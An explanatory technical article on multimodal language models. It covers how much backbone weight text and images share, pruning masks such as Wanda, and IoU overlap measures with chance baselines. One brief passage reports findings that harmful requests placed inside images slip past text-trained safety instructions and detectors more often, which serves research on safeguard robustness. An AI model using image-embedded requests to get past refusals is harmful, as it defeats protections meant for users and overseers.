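# Shared and specialised weights for text, images, video and audio in multimodal language models

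## How one language model processes several kinds of input

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound as well as text. Each type of input is called a modality. Most of these models are built around an ordinary transformer, the neural network design behind text-only chatbots. This transformer, called the language backbone, processes the tokens of every modality. A token is one vector, or list of numbers, in the sequence that a transformer processes. In text, it stands for a word or a piece of a word. The backbone therefore applies the same weights, the numbers learned in training, to a photograph of a heron and a sentence about one. It is less clear how much of the computation the two inputs share. Published figures for the overlap range from about 2% to above 70%, largely because studies count different things.

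### From a photograph to a list of vectors

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, write the usual arrangement as two equations:

P = C(E(X))

O = LLM([P; T])

X is the image, video or audio clip. E is an encoder, a separate network that turns X into a series of feature vectors. C is the connector, a small trained module that converts those features into P, a list of vectors called perceptual tokens that the backbone can take as input. T is the list of text tokens, [P; T] is P followed by T, and O is the output, from which the model picks the next word.

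*ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family as having an encoder with a patch size of 16 pixels and a backbone 28 layers deep and 2,048 numbers wide. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels therefore starts out as 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector then compresses each 2 × 2 group of features into one token, which leaves 300 perceptual tokens. For the question "What bird is this?", a tokenizer splits the text into about five pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The backbone receives all of these, about 305 vectors, as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the closely related Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

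The model receives video as groups of frames. Qwen3-VL puts a timestamp in ordinary text before each group, so a video input is partly text. Anyone measuring which weights respond to video has to decide whether to count the timestamps as video. For audio, Shukor and Cord use a dedicated sound encoder. Their connector in these experiments is a small transformer that reduces any input to ten tokens, so the same photograph can occupy 300 positions in one model and ten in another.

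The second equation simplifies how some recent models work. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the backbone's internal vectors at the first three layers, so visual information enters at these layers as well as at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite uses a variant of the same idea.

### The parts that researchers count

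Each layer of the backbone is a transformer block with two components, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN). Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each component reads from it and adds its output back. Leaving out a rescaling step, one block computes:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself. One backbone can process both perceptual and text tokens because their streams have the same width.

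Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. In the standard form, each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. Tokens exchange information only through these heads. Most language backbones let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can draw on the image, but the representations of the image's tokens are the same whatever the question is.

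The feed-forward network processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a much wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and another matrix returns the result to the width of the stream. A neuron is one hidden unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say roughly that attention heads route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward layers transform features and often retrieve facts.

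Attention heads, neurons and individual weights differ enormously in size. A block 2,048 wide with 16 heads has 8,192 neurons and about 50 million weights, assuming four neurons for every dimension of the stream, a ratio that Elhage and colleagues call typical. Each neuron has 4,096 of those weights, so a photograph and a caption could both depend on the same neuron while relying on different weights inside it. A figure for shared neurons therefore can't be used as a figure for shared weights. Studies also define neurons differently. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) finds many of its shared "neurons" in the key and value matrices of attention, where other studies would not count any neurons.

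### Frozen, fine-tuned and jointly trained backbones

Two backbones of identical shape can have quite different histories, and the history affects what an overlap means.

The least compute-intensive way to build a multimodal model is to freeze a finished text model and train only the connector. This works surprisingly well. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) paired each of three text models with each of three image encoders and trained only a three-layer connector for each pair. The resulting captions, scored by an automated judge, averaged 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf multimodal model. Even the pairs with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, averaged 4.4. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a halfway design in which Microsoft kept the language model frozen and added LoRA modules, small trainable matrices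 that run alongside the frozen ones. Microsoft chose this because, according to the report, full fine-tuning often reduces performance on pure text.

Developers of strong open models more often fine-tune the backbone than freeze it. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the weights on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. The original LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied research model, also has a fine-tuned backbone. Shukor and Cord built variants with the backbone frozen, so results for "LLaVA-1.5" in their work can refer to either kind.

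Joint training mixes the modalities from the first step. One model in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) has no separate image encoder. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, passes each through a single linear projection and feeds the results to the same transformer as the text. Other developers keep a ready-made encoder and mix the data early. The popular label "native multimodal" is not a reliable sign of joint training from the start, because its definition varies. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reserves it for models trained from scratch on mixed data, whereas *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) also applies it to Qwen3-VL, which began as a text model.

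The order in which a model trains on text and images affects how well it predicts each. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) compared training on text first and adding images later with mixing the two throughout, using the same total amount of data. Training on text first gave better predictions on image captions but worse ones on text. The advantage on captions shrank as the models grew, while the disadvantage on text stayed about the same.

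A frozen backbone processes images with weights trained only on text. After fine-tuning, a high overlap between the weights used for text and images could simply reflect the original text training, because the weights may not have changed much. Only in joint training do both modalities shape the weights from the start, and the weights could then become either shared or specialised. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) trained models from scratch on text and visual data and found that, in architectures with separate experts, the experts specialised by modality.

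### What it means to "use" a weight

A dense model uses all its weights for images, in the literal sense that every weight matrix multiplies every token's vector, whatever the token stands for. Models with experts are the exception, because experts are blocks of feed-forward weights that process only the tokens sent to them. A more informative account of which weights a model uses for images requires a narrower definition of "use", and researchers work with at least three.

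Scoring the weights is the method that takes the least computation. Researchers run a sample of images through the model, rank the weights by some measure of importance and keep the highest-ranked ones. Shukor and Cord use the Wanda score, which is a weight's absolute size multiplied by the norm of its input channel, and call the weights they keep "activated". The term is a little misleading, because the weights below the cutoff also multiply the image tokens. Ranking also produces a list of "important" weights for any input, including random noise.

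In a stricter sense, a model uses a weight or neuron for images if performance on images falls when the weight is removed or the neuron's activity is overwritten, which is called ablation. But a model can need a component for reasons that have little to do with images. For example, if the neurons that keep English grammatical are removed, image captions will get worse along with everything else the model writes in English.

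In the most demanding sense, a neuron is responsible for one particular answer if it made the model answer "heron" and not "stork", for example. A common test is activation patching, which copies the neuron's activity from a run on a stork photograph into the run on the heron and checks whether the answer changes. A neuron can be responsible in this sense without being needed. If several neurons each carry enough evidence to change the answer on their own, patching any one of them changes it, but deleting (ablating) any one may change nothing because the others remain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for a single block and without further assumptions, neither the patching effect nor the ablation effect puts a bound on the other.

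*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations in recorded data, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. An importance score involves no intervention, so it belongs on the lowest rung. An ablation averaged over many prompts belongs on the middle rung. It shows that the change matters under the tested conditions, but not whether the component is *the* mechanism. Much of the disagreement about shared weights comes from treating importance scores as ablation results, or from assuming that an ablation identifies a mechanism.

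### Why a text model can handle images at all

Shukor and Cord set out three hypotheses to explain the success of frozen backbones. Under the translation hypothesis, the connector turns the image into something text-like, so the backbone in effect processes only text. Under the separate-subnetworks hypothesis, perceptual tokens stay unlike text, and particular weights inside the backbone handle them. Under the shared-weights hypothesis, perceptual tokens also stay unlike text, but the same weights handle both for some other reason, such as the transformer's architecture.

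Shukor and Cord's measurements are evidence against the complete translation of perceptual inputs into text representations. They averaged the tokens of each input into one vector and compared perceptual and text vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the similarity was about 0.1 for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter text model, and 0.15 for a frozen variant of LLaVA-1.5. Inside the blocks, away from the residual stream, it reached 0.45 and 0.58 respectively.

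Newer work suggests that image tokens resemble text more closely than earlier results indicated. Krojer and colleagues stored the internal vectors of words from about three million captions, then looked up the nearest neighbours of individual image tokens. Across 15 models, an automated judge found that the neighbours sensibly described the image for 68% of tokens, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods that compare tokens only with the model's input or output vocabulary. Image tokens at the input and in the early layers tended to match text vectors from the middle layers, as if the connector delivered them partly processed. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds the same match with middle layers for a subset of image tokens. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a method that generates an image to match a word's internal vector, and finds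 that the images resemble the intended concept from the first layer on.

These results are compatible. If all image vectors had the same large offset from text, the average image would lie far from the average sentence, but the offset might hardly change which word is closest to a given patch. So the translation is probably partial rather than complete. Partial translation also makes shared weights more plausible, since a neuron that responds to a direction meaning "bird" could respond to it in both image and text vectors.

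The fact that one language model can process several kinds of input doesn't show how the work is divided among its weights. The model could use separate subnetworks, shared weights or something in between, and the balance could vary by layer. Shukor and Cord conclude that the weights are mostly shared, but they allow that a small set of modality-specific weights may exist. Their evidence comes from models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly frozen.

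### What depends on the answer

Most interpretability research has studied text. If images run through the same components, many of the results may carry over, such as explanations of how a neuron works, edits that correct false facts, and safeguards that detect harmful requests. Otherwise, each will need new work for every modality. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that succeeds in one setting may fail in another, and moving from text to another modality is a large change.

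*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) ranks neurons by how much they contribute when a model recalls the same fact from text, an image, or both together, and finds a separate set of top neurons for each case. Editing only the text set to change a fact could therefore leave the old fact in place when a user asks with an image.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that simple safety instructions in text protected three models less well when the harmful request was inside an image. *MMAligner* (2026) finds that the refusal boundary a model learned from text stays active under multimodal inputs, which suggests that images don't simply bypass refusal. The weaker protection may instead come from where the image vectors lie relative to the text vectors. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) finds that models with a larger gap between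 image and text embeddings are more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts. A detector fully shared between the modalities could therefore still miss harmful requests in images, because training set its threshold on text.

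## Finding the weights that matter for one input type by pruning

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller. A pruning method ranks weights by importance to decide which to remove, and researchers can use the same ranking to compare modalities.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda (from "weights and activations"), the method Shukor and Cord used to compute their scores. *ConceptPrune* (2024) applies the same score to image generators, but removes the highest-scoring weights so that the model loses a chosen concept.

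### From a set of images to a mask

To make a mask for images, a researcher would follow these steps:

1. Run a sample of images, the calibration data, through the model. Shukor and Cord used 256 examples.
2. At each weight matrix, take the values arriving on each input channel, which is one coordinate of the vectors that the matrix reads. Square them, add them up over all the tokens and take the square root. This gives the channel norm, ||X_j||.
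3. Score the weight that connects input channel j to output i as S_ij = |W_ij| × ||X_j||.
4. Within each row of the matrix, which holds all the weights feeding one output, keep the highest-scoring share. At 30% sparsity, this is 70% of the row.
5. Write 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight removed. The result is the mask.

Each output is a sum of terms W_ij X_j, so deleting one weight removes one term. The size of that term over all the calibration tokens is |W_ij| × ||X_j||, so the score measures how much one output of one matrix changes when one weight is deleted and everything else stays the same.

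Channel norms matter because a small weight on a channel with large values can contribute more than a large weight on an ordinary channel. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in text models above about 6 billion parameters, a few channels carry values about 100 times larger than usual.

Here is a row of four weights at 50% sparsity, scored once on text and once on images:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Kept |
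|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Text channel norm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Text score | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Image channel norm | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Image score | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

Weight 1 is in both masks, weight 3 is only in the text mask, and weight 2 is only in the image mask. The IoU (the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in either mask) is one third.

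Multiplying all the image norms by ten gives scores of 80, 90, 20 and 10, and the same two weights survive because only the relative sizes of the channel norms matter. Shukor and Cord found that perceptual tokens often have much larger norms than text tokens, and a photograph may have 300 tokens while a question has five. Neither difference changes a single-modality mask if it scales every channel equally.

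Little information about the input reaches the mask. In the example, a square matrix 2,048 wide has about 4.2 million weights, but the images affect its mask only through 2,048 channel norms. A layer's query, key and value matrices share the same norms because they take the same vectors as input. The weight sizes are the same for every modality, so very large weights tend to be kept in all the masks. Some overlap is therefore likely even when two modalities use quite different channels.

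### Why weights compete within a row

Sun and colleagues chose to compare weights within each row based on experiments. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a text model, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The intact model scored 5.68. Pruning by rank across each whole matrix raised the score to 7.95, while pruning by rank within rows raised it to 7.26. The researchers concluded that language models need a balanced share of weights for every output. In two image classifiers, however, ranking across the whole matrix worked slightly better.

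They also tried ranking the weights within each input channel. All the weights in such a group have the same channel norm, so only their size affects the ranking. This would be useless for comparing modalities, since the text and image masks would be identical regardless of how the model processes text and images.

Row-wise ranking also means that only a feed-forward neuron's outgoing weights can show that images never activate it. The neuron's incoming weights form a row, so at 30% sparsity it keeps 70% of them whether or not images activate it. Its outgoing weights form a column in the next matrix. If images never activate the neuron, those weights all score zero and can all be pruned.

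Wanda prunes one layer before measuring the next, so the norms in later layers come from a partly pruned model. That makes sense for compression, but in a comparison of modalities, the masks at layer 20 would reflect 19 layers of different pruning as well as different inputs. Recording all the norms on the intact model would avoid this.

### What other scores contain

Wanda is one of several ways to score a weight, and they differ in how much information about the input they use. Sun and colleagues report the perplexities below for LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, without retraining.

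| Score | Formula | Information about the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|W_ij\| | None | 17.29 |
| Wanda | \|W_ij\| × \|\|X_j\|\| | Size of the signal on each channel | 7.26 |
| SparseGPT | \|W_ij\|² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj | Signal size, and how channels vary together | 7.22 |
| SNIP (gradient) | \|W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij\| | Estimated effect on the model's final error, L | 231.48 |

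Weight magnitude can't show which weights matter for one modality, because it gives the same mask for every input. It is also a poor guide to which weights matter to a language model's performance. Removing 10% of Pythia-12B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from 8.59 to 127.76, while removing 10% with Wanda left it at 8.59.

SparseGPT is a second-order method, so it accounts for interactions between channels. The matrix XᵀX contains how strongly each pair of channels varies together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If two channels carry nearly the same signal, removing a weight on one can be offset through the other, so SparseGPT gives the weights on both channels a lower score. Wanda does not account for this redundancy. If λ is set to zero and only the diagonal of XᵀX is kept, the SparseGPT score becomes the square of the Wanda score, and the two scores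 rank the weights identically.

SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the removed ones, which makes it less suitable for finding which of the *original* weights a modality uses. The gain in perplexity was tiny, and computing its scores took 203 seconds, compared with about half a second for Wanda.

Gradient scores are the only ones in the table that depend on the model's final output, so they seem closest to measuring which weights matter. They use a first-order Taylor approximation, in which setting a weight w to zero changes the error by about −w × ∂L/∂w. This is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a large weight is a large change. Three other scores based on the sensitivity of the error gave perplexities between 89 and 349. These methods were designed for pruning before or during training, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but a score that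 uses more relevant information still doesn't necessarily produce a better mask.

### Which tokens to count

A mask "for images" also depends on which tokens are used to compute the norms. Shukor and Cord used only the perceptual tokens of a visual question, without the question text. For text, they used captions without the images. This separates the modalities more cleanly than using the text that follows an image, because those text tokens already contain image information through attention. In a test with the text model OPT at 30% sparsity, task performance differed only slightly between masks based on perceptual tokens, text tokens or both, and was best with both.

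The choice of which tokens to count made more difference in the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT. *TAMP* (Lee, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) removed half the weights of the model's backbone with Wanda. Counting all tokens gave 63.2 on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and 1,361 on the perception part of MME, a broader test of image understanding. Counting only language tokens lowered the ChartQA score to 62.2 but raised the MME score to 1,468. The intact model scored 69.2 and 1,588. Counting only language tokens was therefore enough to find most of the weights needed for these visual tasks, although including image tokens helped slightly with reading charts.

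When the calibration data mixes modalities, the number of tokens matters again. The squared norms add up, so in the worked example a combined text and image sample has norms of about 2.2, 3.2, 3.2 and 2.2. The scores are 8.9, 9.5, 6.3 and 2.2, which give the image mask. With sixty times as many image tokens, the text would have almost no effect on the norms. Lee and colleagues measured this bias in real models and found that the norms over all tokens most resembled those of the modality with the most tokens.

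Repetition can also distort a mask computed from images alone. If 200 of the 300 tokens in a photograph of a heron show blue sky, they add 200 nearly identical terms to each squared norm, while the heron may add ten. The resulting mask mostly reflects the weights that carry signals from the sky.

TAMP tries to correct for this by selecting tokens separately in each layer:

1. It scores each token by how strongly the last token in the sequence attends to it.
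2. It raises the score of tokens whose nearest neighbours also score highly, where "near" means that the layer produces similar outputs for them.
3. It picks the highest-scoring token, lowers the scores of that token's neighbours and repeats.
4. It stops once the selected tokens represent the whole set well enough, and computes the Wanda norms on those tokens alone.

With this selection, LLaVA-NeXT kept 89.5% of its original performance at 50% sparsity, compared with 86.0% for plain Wanda. Choosing 100 tokens at random gave 85.3%, so using fewer tokens did not help alone. On VideoLLaMA2, a model for video and audio, the full procedure (92.3%) did worse than keeping every token with above-average attention (93.5%).

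TAMP also keeps more weights in layers whose outputs vary more between tokens, which brought LLaVA-NeXT to 90.9%. A study of overlap between masks would have to account for these differences between layers, because the chance that two masks share a weight depends on how many weights each layer keeps.

In *Mostly Text, Smart Visuals*, Li, Qian and Han (2026) criticise TAMP for selecting text and image tokens in one shared process. Their method keeps every text token and adds only the image tokens that change most within a layer, about 15 per example in LLaVA-NeXT. Adding several times as many image tokens made results worse. On three benchmarks, the model kept 98.6% of its performance with the full method and 97.5% when the image tokens were chosen at random, while plain Wanda averaged about 96.0%. More than half of the gain over Wanda therefore came from rebalancing text and images, and the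 rest from choosing better image tokens. TAMP's random sample was drawn from all tokens and left the imbalance in place, which probably explains why it didn't help.

These compression methods search for the mixture of modalities that best preserves the model. A researcher comparing modalities should instead keep them separate and watch for repetition within each. Selecting image tokens by attention would also change what the mask means, because it would mark the weights that matter for the parts of the picture relevant to a particular prompt.

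### Sample size and extreme values

Wanda needs little data. Sun and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 7.46 for LLaMA-7B with one text sequence, and 7.26 with 128 or 2,048. SparseGPT, which has to estimate relations between channels, had a perplexity of 10.22 with one sequence. For image classifiers, however, Sun and colleagues used 4,096 images to get a stable result, so the text figure may not apply to images.

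Two quite different masks can also give the same perplexity, so stable performance is limited evidence that the masks themselves are stable. A direct check would compare masks made from two separate samples of the same modality. Without this check, some of the difference between the text and image masks could be sampling noise.

Extreme values can bias a mask even in a large sample. Because the norm squares each value, one token with a value of 1,000 on some channel counts as much as 10,000 tokens with a value of 10. Shukor and Cord found tokens with enormous norms in both text and perceptual inputs, and identified them as the tokens that mark the start of the sequence or a division within it. In their LLaVA variants, such tokens appeared mainly in the system message, the fixed instructions at the beginning of every prompt. They left this message out of their analysis. If they had included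 it, the same strong signal would have affected every mask, and the modalities could have looked more alike than they are.

In the standard transformer design, a normalisation step evens out token sizes before the query, key, value and first feed-forward matrices, but not before the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. Extreme tokens are therefore more likely to distort the masks of those last two matrices.

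### An earlier way to separate modalities

*MULTIFLOW* (Farina, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) addresses the modality problem in two older models, BLIP and XVLM. XVLM has one encoder for images, another for text and a third that merges them, so most of its weights belong to a known modality from the start.

MULTIFLOW scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average strength of the signals leaving its input channel and the average strength of those reaching its output. The score doesn't distinguish modalities, but the method treats image weights, text weights and merging weights separately when setting how many each layer keeps. For each group, it ranks all the weights by size and counts how many of the largest lie in each layer. The layer then keeps that number of weights, choosing those with the highest scores.

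Farina and colleagues tested the parts of the method by having XVLM find the right caption for an image. At 63% sparsity, the full method ranked the right caption first 77.4% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the unpruned model. Setting the layer quotas without separating the modalities gave 76.7%. Ranking all the scores in the model together gave 0.01%, far below the 21.5% for random pruning, because it removed nearly all the weights from some parts of the model. Separating the modalities helped more at 90% sparsity, where it raised accuracy from 35.6% to 46.9%.

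Raw scores from different layers or modalities are evidently not on a common scale. But MULTIFLOW's solution doesn't work for a shared language backbone, which has no separate group of image weights to rank. In that case, we have to use the calibration data to find the weights that matter for images.

The MULTIFLOW results also come from models that Farina and colleagues fine-tuned after pruning, so the remaining weights could have taken over lost functions. *Prune Once* (2026) presents a later method that needs no retraining. This is better for measurement, because any remaining performance comes from weights the model already had.

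### Signal size and function

Pruning scores do help identify weights that matter. When Farina and colleagues inverted their mask and kept the lowest-scoring weights, XVLM found the right caption only 7.2% of the time, much less often than with random pruning. But a weight can score highly because it carries a large signal, even if it does nothing specific to images.

Suppose one channel has a value of 5 on every image token, while another has a value of 10 on the one token in a hundred that shows a beak and zero elsewhere. Over 10,000 tokens, the constant channel has a norm of 500 and the beak channel a norm of 100. For weights of equal size, Wanda scores those on the constant channel five times higher, although that channel can't help the model tell one image from another. Wanda also scores each matrix separately, so a weight can score highly even if later layers don't use its output or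 cancel it out.

A single mask can affect visual tasks very differently. Li and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of LLaVA-NeXT's backbone. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, barely changed, from 87.8 to 88.0. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, it fell from 60.1 to 25.4. On VizWiz, a set of questions asked by blind people about their own photographs, it rose from 57.7 to 60.7. A mask that looks adequate on one image test can therefore be missing weights that another depends on. It is also unclear from these scores whether pruning damaged the processing of the image or of the text, so Li and colleagues also gave each kind of token its own copy of the weights and pruned the copies separately.

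## Measuring the overlap between two sets of weights

A mask for text and a mask for images are both sets of weights. The usual measure of how far two sets agree is the IoU, which is short for intersection over union and also known as Jaccard overlap:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets have an IoU of 1, and sets with nothing in common have an IoU of 0. If two masks of equal size share 79% of their weights, their IoU is only 0.65, because the denominator also includes the weights that appear in only one mask. One researcher could therefore report "79% shared" and another "an overlap of 65%" for the same pair of masks.

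### The overlap that chance produces

Suppose one mask keeps a share *a* of the weights, another keeps a share *b*, and the two choices are unrelated. A given weight is then in both masks with probability ab, and in at least one with probability a + b − ab. The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

chance IoU = ab / (a + b − ab)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that this is exact when each unit enters each set independently. Their units are places such as islands, and each set contains the places where one of the two species lives, but the mathematics is the same.

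If both masks keep the same share k, the formula simplifies to k / (2 − k). The chance level is then 0.54 at 30% sparsity (k = 0.7), 0.33 at 50% sparsity, and about 0.0005 for sets that keep only the top 0.1% of units.

Wanda keeps a fixed number of weights in each row, so the selections aren't fully independent. *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, a study of brain networks, gives the calculation for sets of fixed size, which averages over every possible number of shared units. The difference matters only for tiny sets. Two random pairs from a row of four weights have an expected IoU of 0.39, compared with 0.33 if independence is assumed, while in a row of 2,048 the two values are practically equal. The text and image masks in the earlier four-weight example had an IoU of one third, so they overlapped no more than random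 masks would.

Shukor and Cord observed that their masks overlapped more as sparsity fell, and concluded that higher sparsity selects weights that are more specific to a modality. That may be true, but random masks also overlap more as sparsity falls.

The chance level also depends on where the masks keep their weights. Suppose two masks each keep half of a model's weights, and both keep 90% of the weights in the same half of the layers and 10% in the other half. Even if the choices within each layer are random, the IoU is about 0.69, more than double the 0.33 expected if the choices were random across the whole model. With layer quotas like TAMP's, a single formula for the whole model would therefore make the masks look more alike than they are.

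### Normalised IoU and the ratio to chance

A common correction rescales the IoU so that the chance level becomes 0 and identical sets still score 1:

normalised IoU = (IoU − chance) / (1 − chance)

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, use this measure to compare the parts of a model that matter for the same task in text and in images. They estimate the overlap expected by chance by drawing random sets of the same sizes. They also score neurons and attention heads separately and average the two results, because neurons far outnumber heads and would otherwise dominate a combined score.

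Another option is to divide the observed IoU by the chance level. Here is what both corrections do to a raw IoU of 0.65:

| Share kept in each set | Chance IoU | Normalised IoU | Observed ÷ chance | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (30% sparsity) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.63 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.65 | about 1,300 | about 2,000 |

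For large sets, the ratio can never get far above 1, so a ratio of 1.2 may look negligible when it isn't. For very small sets, the ratio can be high even when the overlap is slight, so a paper that reports only the ratio can make the sets look heavily shared. If two sets of the top 0.1% have an IoU of 0.02, the overlap is 40 times the chance level, but the normalised IoU is only 0.02 and about 96% of each set is missing from the other. The ratio is a good guide to whether two sets are related at all, and the normalised IoU is a good guide to how close they are to being identical.

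Neither correction works well for sets of different sizes. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, the sets for text tasks contain 7% of the components on average, and those for image tasks contain 15%. If every member of a 7% set also belonged to a 15% set, the IoU would be 0.47 and the normalised IoU 0.44, even though the smaller set is wholly shared. Reporting the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one helps here.

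The measured overlap also depends on whether researchers compare the weights they keep or the weights they remove. If two masks at 30% sparsity have an IoU of 0.65 for their kept weights, the IoU for their removed weights is only 0.34. Normalising brings the two figures closer, to 0.24 and 0.20. The consistency index gives the same value for kept and removed weights when the two sets are the same size. It is (rd − m²) / (m(d − m)), where r is the number of units the sets share, m is the number in each set and d is the total number of units. For this pair of masks, it is 0.29. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses the index to check whether a model selects the same medical predictors from different samples of patients.

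### Why random masks are a weak baseline for Wanda

All of these corrections compare the overlap with what two random sets would share. That baseline is far too lenient for Wanda masks, because every modality's scores include the same weight sizes. In the four-weight example, choosing by weight size alone would keep weights 1 and 2, the same weights the image mask keeps, so the text mask overlaps no more with the image mask than with a mask that ignores the input.

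In real models, weight size accounts for most of a Wanda mask. *All-in-One* (2026) finds that, in one layer of each of two text models, Wanda and magnitude pruning agree on 91.7% of the removed weights in Qwen3-4B and 94.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) also compared masks from several pruning methods, including random pruning, in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The two most similar masks came from methods that rank groups of weights by slightly different measures of their size.

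Two masks that both closely match the magnitude mask must have a high IoU with each other. Suppose a text mask and an image mask each share 91.7% of their removed weights with the magnitude mask. Each differs from it in 8.3% of those weights, so they must share at least 83.4% with each other. The IoU of their removed weights is then at least 0.72, even if text and images have high norms in unrelated channels. At 50% sparsity, that is a normalised IoU of at least 0.57. If image tokens have more uneven channel norms than text tokens, the image mask would match the magnitude mask less closely and the bound would be lower.

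A statistically significant overlap can still be barely above chance. Chung and colleagues also derive how much the IoU of independent sets varies by chance. For a matrix of 4.2 million weights at 50% sparsity, the standard deviation is about 0.0002. An IoU of 0.335 would then be overwhelming evidence that the masks are not independent, even though it exceeds the chance level by less than 0.002.

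### A floor and a ceiling

A magnitude-only mask at the same sparsity makes a more useful baseline. It is the Wanda mask with every channel norm set to the same value, so it takes almost no extra work. If text and image masks overlap more with each other than either does with the magnitude mask, that is good evidence that the two inputs strongly activate some of the same channels. A smaller overlap is harder to interpret, because two masks that depart from weight size in unrelated ways will also overlap less with each other than with the magnitude mask. Researchers could get a more exact baseline by shuffling one modality's norms among the channels before scoring, which keeps the weight sizes and the spread of the norms but breaks any link between the two modalities.

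A mask can differ from the magnitude mask on only a few weights and still lead to very different performance. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and ran general, commonsense, coding and maths tests. Magnitude pruning retained 9.5% of the model's original performance, while Wanda retained between 34% and 38%, depending on the calibration data.

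Researchers can estimate a ceiling for the overlap between text and images by comparing masks from two samples of the same modality, since masks from different modalities are unlikely to agree better. It is good practice to repeat this several times, because one pair isn't enough when the differences are small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resamples the dataset, repeats the search for important parts on each new sample, and reports the mean and variance of the IoU over all pairs of results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies five text models, sets found from the same group of inputs overlapped more than sets from different groups, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. A randomly chosen same-group pair had a higher IoU than a randomly chosen different-group pair only 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

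Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, used a ceiling of this kind to compare languages. They pruned Llama-3 8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, using three samples of text per language, and measured how much the three masks overlapped. They then compared the weights that all three runs had removed across German, English and Chinese. In the query, key and value matrices of the first layer, the IoU between languages was above 0.95. It was lower in the attention output matrix, but the masks for that matrix also varied more between samples of a single language, especially after layer 20. Without the same-language comparison, some sampling noise would have looked like specialisation by language.

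The choice of samples also affects the ceiling. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, the model retained 1.3% of its coding performance when the samples were web text and 8.4% when they were maths problems, although its average performance was almost the same. Two samples of text can evidently preserve different abilities. The ceiling will therefore usually be higher when the samples are two halves of one dataset than when they come from different datasets. A comparison of photographs with web text should probably use a ceiling based on different datasets.

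High overlap between samples is not enough without a baseline for comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could get a perfect overlap by always selecting the same parts, whatever the task. Magnitude pruning selects the same parts for every task.

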